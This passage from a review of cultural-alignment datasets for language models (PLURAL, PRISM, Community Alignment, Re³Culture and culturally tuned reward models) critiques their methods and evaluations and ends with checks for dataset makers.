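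For each person and each group of questions, a language model received the person's demographic details, the questions and the person's answers. It wrote five examples, each with a request for advice, a reply that the person would prefer and one that they would reject. In one request, a Zimbabwean asks whether caring for elderly parents may come before military service. A second prompt expanded the replies to the length people expect from a chatbot. Agarwal and colleagues report about 500,000 examples, although five for each combination of 2,000 people and 41 question groups would make only 410,000.

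In this design, a respondent who disagrees with most compatriots contributes as many examples as anyone else, which is a large improvement on one average answer per culture. But the respondents never saw the replies they supposedly prefer, and the language model was told to "take sides" and argue strongly for the person's answer. PLURAL may therefore record correctly which side people are on but exaggerate how strongly they feel, since someone who only leaned towards an answer in the survey can end up with an emphatic argument for it. In one printed example, a factory worker who has seen two accidents in a month is thinking of joining an unofficial strike, and the preferred reply firmly tells the worker not to join.

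Agarwal and colleagues tested whether a classifier could identify a person's country. It was right 78.0 per cent of the time from the generated examples and 89.4 per cent from the survey answers, so the examples lost some of the difference between countries. The researchers also read 50 examples and found 98 per cent faithful to the person's answers, though they noticed a few slips, such as a cannabis shop in Japan.

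To check the spread within countries, they measured the distance between each pair of compatriots, first in the survey and then in the examples. The two sets of distances differed by only about 5 per cent of the average distance. But each set had first been divided by its own overall average to make the two kinds of data comparable, so the check would have given the same result if the language models had halved every difference between people, within and between countries. It shows that disagreement within countries stayed about the same relative to disagreement overall, but not that the people in PLURAL disagree as much as the real respondents did.

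### How much of the gain is about the country?

Agarwal and colleagues used direct preference optimisation to train a separate version of Llama 3.1 8B for each of India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. Each version answered 900 dilemmas, 100 for each of GLOBE's nine dimensions, and another model graded the replies from 1 to 7. Training reduced the average distance between these grades and the country's published GLOBE scores by between 15.7 per cent (Japan) and 27.7 per cent (India). Naming the country in the prompt reduced it by 1.4 to 6.3 per cent, which could be due to chance.

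With about 5,000 examples for India, data based on real survey answers reduced the error by 18.1 per cent, compared with 7.0 per cent for data that the same procedure produced from invented personas. The gains were smaller on two other models, at 6 to 7 per cent for Brazil.

GLOBE's scores are a questionable target because they are country averages of middle managers' answers. A model that matched them perfectly would have learned one number per dimension for each country, drawn from an unrepresentative group. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

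The trained models were also very alike. The GLOBE profiles of the five countries are 0.494 points apart on average, while the five trained models were only 0.089 apart, or 18 per cent as far. For India, the error fell from 1.304 to 0.943, an improvement of 0.361. If a model trained on another country's data differs from the Indian one by 0.089, its error for India can be at most 1.032, still an improvement of 0.272. Training on Brazilian or Malaysian data would therefore probably have produced about three quarters of the gain for India. Training seems mainly to have moved all five models in the same direction, away from Llama's default responses and towards what the five countries have in common.

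Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies kept more of the difference between countries, at 23 per cent after one pass through the data and 30 per cent after two. The mathematics of preference optimisation suggests one reason. Suppose that, in the same situation, a share $s$ of a country's respondents prefer "stay" to "leave". The training loss is lowest when

$$\frac{p(\text{stay})/p_{\text{ref}}(\text{stay})}{p(\text{leave})/p_{\text{ref}}(\text{leave})} = \left(\frac{s}{1-s}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

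Agarwal and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1. If 70 per cent prefer "stay", the right-hand side is about 4,800, so a model that initially gave both answers equally often would end up advising her to stay 99.98 per cent of the time. In a country where 60 per cent prefer "stay", the figure would be 98.3 per cent. The minority view almost disappears in both countries, and a difference of ten percentage points shrinks to less than two. The loss for supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, is lowest when the model gives each answer as often as the examples do, so it would advise her to stay 70 per cent of the time in the first country and 60 per cent in the second. Actual training stops long before it reaches these limits, and PLURAL's requests all differ, so the calculation shows only a tendency. Still, a developer can put disagreement into the data and get a model that expresses almost none.

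### Typical of Japan, or right for a Japanese person?

Agarwal and colleagues also asked 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan which of two replies was "more typical of values commonly held" in their country, without telling them which model had written each. Evaluators chose the model trained on PLURAL over the untrained one with a probability of 0.72 in India, 0.71 in Japan and 0.58 in Brazil, where the preference could be due to chance. The researchers had picked the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' scores differed most, so ordinary users would notice the difference less often.

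These are judgements about what is typical of a country, and a panel can agree on them and still be wrong. The evaluators also said which reply was closer to their own values, but Agarwal and colleagues did not analyse those answers because they considered the sample too small to estimate what a country's people value. That is a fair reason not to generalise from personal answers, but a sample of mostly young men is no more representative when the question is about typicality. One Japanese evaluator wrote that society there emphasises harmony, but "I personally place more importance on individual expression and human diversity", so a model could do well in this test by giving that person advice they don't want.

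Agarwal and colleagues chose to reproduce contested values. If a respondent said that bribery is justifiable, or that men have more right to a job than women, PLURAL contains replies that argue for that view. They leave it to others to decide what a model should do with such views. This is the right choice for a record of what people think, because removing unpopular answers would misrepresent the survey. But a developer who trains an adviser on the whole dataset trains it to give those answers as advice. The trained models' scores on gender equality hardly changed. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that Llama's earlier safety training interfered, so the developer can't assume either that a model has learned such views or that it hasn't.

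### Letting people choose

Another approach is to show people replies and ask which they prefer. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records 8,011 conversations in which 1,500 people born in 75 countries talked to 21 language models about subjects they chose and rated the replies. Participants gave their own preferences and did not have to guess those of their compatriots. Each rating is linked to a profile in which the person describes their values in their own words.

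PRISM covers many countries, but most have few participants. The participants were English-speaking online workers, and Agarwal and colleagues note that over 65 per cent were white and over 40 per cent came from Britain or the United States. They counted nine participants from India, nine from Japan and one from Brazil, so although developers can learn a good deal about individuals from PRISM, they can learn hardly anything about Brazilians in general.

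Kirk and colleagues also used the ratings to simulate what happens when a small panel picks one model for everybody. In the American sample, the most popular model would be a person's first choice out of four only 45 per cent of the time. Compared with a representative panel, a panel of 100 white Americans tended to choose a model that suited the population as a whole at least as well but suited non-white Americans less well, a loss that an average rating would hide.

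People can only choose among the replies they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Only some people would want comfort that draws on their faith. If none of the candidate replies mentions faith, the data can't show who wanted it.

To see how common this problem is, researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each everyday request, people chose among three replies written to express different values and one default reply. In every country, preferences were spread widely over the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, with most people near the middle. The English replies of 21 language models matched only 41 per cent of people's preferences. When the researchers sampled four replies from a model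 in the usual way, only 15 per cent of the sets included one that leaned towards traditional values.

Their remedy was to tell a single model to write four replies at once that "represent diverse values", which raised the figure from 15 to 60 per cent. Models fine-tuned on choices among these more varied replies expressed the intended values better than the original model in about 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons, up from about half. Because a language model stood in for the annotators, the experiment shows that a model can learn a wider range of values from such data, but not that users would like the result.

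The resulting dataset, Community Alignment, contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, two thirds of them in languages other than English. At least ten people compared replies to each of 2,582 requests, so for these requests a developer can see whether a reply won narrowly or overwhelmingly, which a single preference pair does not show.

| | PLURAL | PRISM | Community Alignment |
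|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2,000 survey respondents | 1,500 online workers | 3,603 paid annotators |
| Countries | 20 | 75 countries of birth | 5 |
| What people supplied | Answers to a value survey | Ratings of replies to their own requests | Choices among four replies, for set requests and their own |
| Language | English | Almost all English | 66% not English |
| Main weakness | Respondents never saw the replies | Few people from most countries | No country in East Asia, Africa or the Middle East |

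Community Alignment and *CAReDiO*, the dataset built from answers that are common in one culture and rare in others, both use a language model to produce varied replies. In *CAReDiO* a model also assigns replies to cultures, whereas in Community Alignment people's preferences determine this, so if Indians and Americans both prefer "talk it over with your father", the data will show it.

### Why did they choose that reply?

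A choice between two replies is still weak evidence about values, because people may prefer a reply for being clearer or more accurate. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify the reasons PRISM's participants gave for their ratings in conversations about values or controversies. Only 11.4 per cent mentioned agreement with the reply's values, while 55.7 per cent mentioned helpfulness. Agreement with values was no more common for the pairs of replies that differed most in their values, at 10.4 per cent. A developer who trains a "Mexican" model on Mexicans' ratings may therefore mostly be teaching it qualities that people everywhere like in a chatbot.

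For their own dataset, Re³Culture, the researchers asked more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore about values directly. Participants picked realistic situations, ranked the values that mattered in each and wrote the reply they thought right. They did this once from their own perspective and once according to what they believed their community expects.

The results suggest that general questionnaires are a poor guide to what people prioritise in concrete situations. Participants' answers to Schwartz's questionnaire predicted which of two values they would rank higher in a given situation only about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Their rankings also varied by subject, with conformity above self-direction in questions of law and rights but well below it in decisions about their own lives. So even if the woman had filled in a questionnaire,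 the model would do better to ask what matters to her about this job and this illness.

People can also reach the same answer for different reasons. A participant in Singapore and one in China both wanted media companies held responsible for misinformation, but the first cared about accuracy and the second about public order. A dataset that records only the answer would show them as agreeing, and a model trained on it might wrongly predict that they would also agree when accurate news causes disorder.

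Demographic groups in the same country differed by 0.306 on the questionnaire, nearly as much as the four countries differed from each other (0.354). Noisier averages for small groups inflate the first figure, but demographic groups, such as age groups, also differed from their country's full sample more than random groups did. Yao, Hwang and colleagues then had language models simulate the participants. In nearly every country, the simulated answers were closer to what participants thought their community expected than to what they valued themselves. This is direct evidence against filling a dataset with simulated answers.

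Re³Culture has its own bias towards cultural difference. Language models first removed questions they predicted people from different cultures would answer similarly, and the dataset then kept only those that participants rated highly for cultural distinctiveness. The woman's dilemma would have been left out if participants had thought that daughters everywhere face it in much the same way. The dataset is therefore a good source on how people reason about such situations, but a poor measure of how much the four countries differ. Re³Culture aimed for broad coverage of ages, regions and ethnic groups but doesn't claim that its samples mirror the populations. All participants were already somewhat familiar with language models.

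### What happens when a model learns only the differences

Developers can also build cultural preferences into reward models. A reward model gives each reply a score, and developers use the scores to train a chatbot. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Deepak et al., 2026) started from a "global" reward model trained on general preferences and adapted it to seven countries, including Chile, South Africa and Israel, using PRISM ratings from people there.

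They first kept only the pairs on which the country's participants disagreed with the global model, about a third to a half of the data. They then gave less weight to the pairs with the strongest disagreement. If $p$ is the probability that the global model gives to the participant's preferred reply being the better one, the weight in its simplest form is

$$W = \min\left(\frac{p}{1-p},\,1\right)$$

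A pair with a $p$ of 0.4 gets a weight of 0.67, and one with a $p$ of 0.1 gets 0.11. Oh and colleagues reason that a mild disagreement probably reflects a real difference in taste, while an extreme one may be a mistake or a harmful view.

They tested how often each reward model picked the reply that people from the country preferred. The table shows averages over the seven countries for a small reward model from OpenAssistant and a larger one, Tülu 3.

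| Training | OpenAssistant (%) | Tülu 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (global model) | 58.6 | 62.6 |
| All of the country's pairs | 62.1 | 62.9 |
| Only pairs that disagree with the global model | 46.9 | 39.1 |
| All pairs, weighted | 61.1 | 63.0 |
| Disagreeing pairs, weighted and tuned | 63.4 | 61.8 |

The third row matters most for anyone building cultural data. Models trained only on what set a country apart did worse than chance at predicting what its people liked. They had become good at predicting the unusual preferences, with 63 per cent correct for OpenAssistant on the pairs where the country and the global model disagreed, but had lost the ability to predict the ordinary ones. *CAReDiO* selects training examples on a similar principle, as do Xu and colleagues, who kept only answers that changed when the prompt named a country. Both used supervised fine-tuning on chosen answers, which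 may do less damage because it doesn't train the model to reject anything.

The full method is harder to judge. It scored 1.3 points higher than training on all the data with the smaller model, but about one point lower with the larger one. On questions from global opinion surveys, it raised the average similarity between the model's answers and people's answers from 83 to 90 per cent, but the average covers only four countries, which the researchers selected partly because the method had already worked well there. The samples are also small, since a country with 40 participants would have about six people in the test set.

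Oh and colleagues acknowledge that countries aren't uniform, that all the data are in English, even for Chile and Mexico, and that disagreement with a global model isn't the same as authentic culture. The weighting also treats the global model as a standard of good sense. Where a country's people differ sharply from the mainstream, as Nigerians and Americans do over homosexuality, the method plays down the largest real differences. A developer might want that for some values, but it is a moral decision and shouldn't be left to a formula.

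### Nationality as a first guess

When a user says nothing about their values, a model needs a starting guess. Yao, Hwang and colleagues suggest treating information about a community as a "revisable prior" that should give way to what the user says. A statistical rule can set how quickly it should give way.

Say that the model wants to estimate how much weight a person gives to living near her parents. It starts from the country mean $m$ and then gets $n$ answers from her, with an average of $\bar{y}$. The best estimate is

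$$\hat{v} = \frac{n}{n+k}\,\bar{y} + \frac{k}{n+k}\,m, \qquad k = \frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_W^2}$$

where $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance of the error in a single answer and $\sigma_W^2$ is the variance of people's true values within the country. If a typical survey question is half noise, the two variances are equal and $k$ is 1. One answer from the woman then gets 50 per cent of the weight, and three answers get 75 per cent.

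If the mean in the woman's country is 4 on a five-point scale and her own answers average 2, the estimate for her is 3 after one answer and 2.5 after three. If the American mean is 3.5, an American who gave the same three answers would get an estimate of about 2.4. The gap between the two estimates therefore shrinks from half a point before any answers to an eighth of a point after three. One answer reduces the typical error of the guess by 29 per cent, and three reduce it by 50 per cent. Knowing her country reduced it by only 2.5 per cent when 5 per cent of the variation lay between countries.

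This assumes that her answers are about the value in question and that their errors are independent. Remarks about related matters should count for less. With a $k$ of 4, one answer gets 20 per cent of the weight and three answers get 43 per cent. The starting guess needn't be a country mean, and for some values a person's occupation or class might give a better one.

A developer can't build this rule into a model directly, but can choose data from which a model could learn something like it. Abels and colleagues' work on calibrated value personas suggests a way to do this. Each persona is a short description based on a real respondent's survey answers. The personas predicted country averages better than demographic profiles did, and the gains were largest for countries that models usually get wrong, such as Ghana. Describing a person's values in words also worked better than listing the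 survey answers as examples, and a fairly small number of personas gave most of the benefit.

Alignment data could include such a description in the request itself. If two Indian respondents prefer opposite replies to the same request, a model given only the label "India" can at best follow the majority. If each request also describes what the person cares about, the model can learn which reply suits each person. Abels and colleagues did not train models this way, and they warn that good predictions of averages don't imply good predictions of individuals. They tested their method only on the World Values Survey, whose cultural map models may already have learned well. A developer would also have to check that the descriptions help, since in a preliminary test, statements about people's values made GPT-5.1's answers more typical of their groups.

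### Checks for a dataset maker

The evidence supports some checks that a dataset maker could run before releasing data or a model. Several are inferences, because nobody has yet shown that they lead to better advice.

1. **Measure the difference before writing about it.** For each value, calculate the between-country share from individual survey answers. If it is only a few per cent, as for much of individualism–collectivism, both countries should get nearly the same mix of preferred replies. This follows from the survey evidence, but no study has compared models trained with and without such a rule.

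2. **Keep what people share.** Include requests to which people in most countries would prefer the same reply. The reward models that Oh and colleagues trained only on disagreements are a direct test of leaving these out, and they failed it.

3. **Let people from the country choose among varied replies.** A language model can write the candidates, but shouldn't decide which one is Indian. Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested the benefit of more varied candidates, though with a model as the judge.

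4. **Ask for a person's own view and for what is typical, and label them separately.** Re³Culture shows that the two differ. It is an inference that training on people's own views would produce better advice.

5. **Compare the spread in original units.** Have the trained model answer survey questions as many different people, and check the standard deviation within each country against the human one. Dividing by an overall average, as the PLURAL check did, can hide a loss. Studies of trained models have already found large losses this way.

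6. **Score each country's model against the other countries.** If the model trained for Brazil comes almost as close to India as the one trained for India does, the gain has little to do with India. The small distances between PLURAL's models make this likely. The researchers behind *CAReDiO* ran a version of the test on China, Japan and South Korea, where most of the apparent improvement came from a worse fit with the neighbours.

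7. **Change one detail at a time.** Send the model the woman's request with only her nationality changed, and then with only her wish changed from keeping the job to staying with her father. Her wish should change the advice far more than her nationality does. This is an inference from the weighting rule. Repeating the test with reworded requests would show whether the shifts are larger than those that wording alone produces.

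8. **Have dissenters judge the advice.** Recruit people who disagree with their country's majority on the value in question, and ask whether the reply would help them. Evaluations by typicality can't detect a model that fails these people. No study described here has recruited evaluators in this way.

9. **Mark contested values and decide about them openly.** PLURAL's replies in favour of bribery or of men's greater right to jobs belong in a record of opinion. Whether they also belong in the training of an adviser is a question the developer has to answer, and a label on each such example would at least allow someone else to answer it differently.
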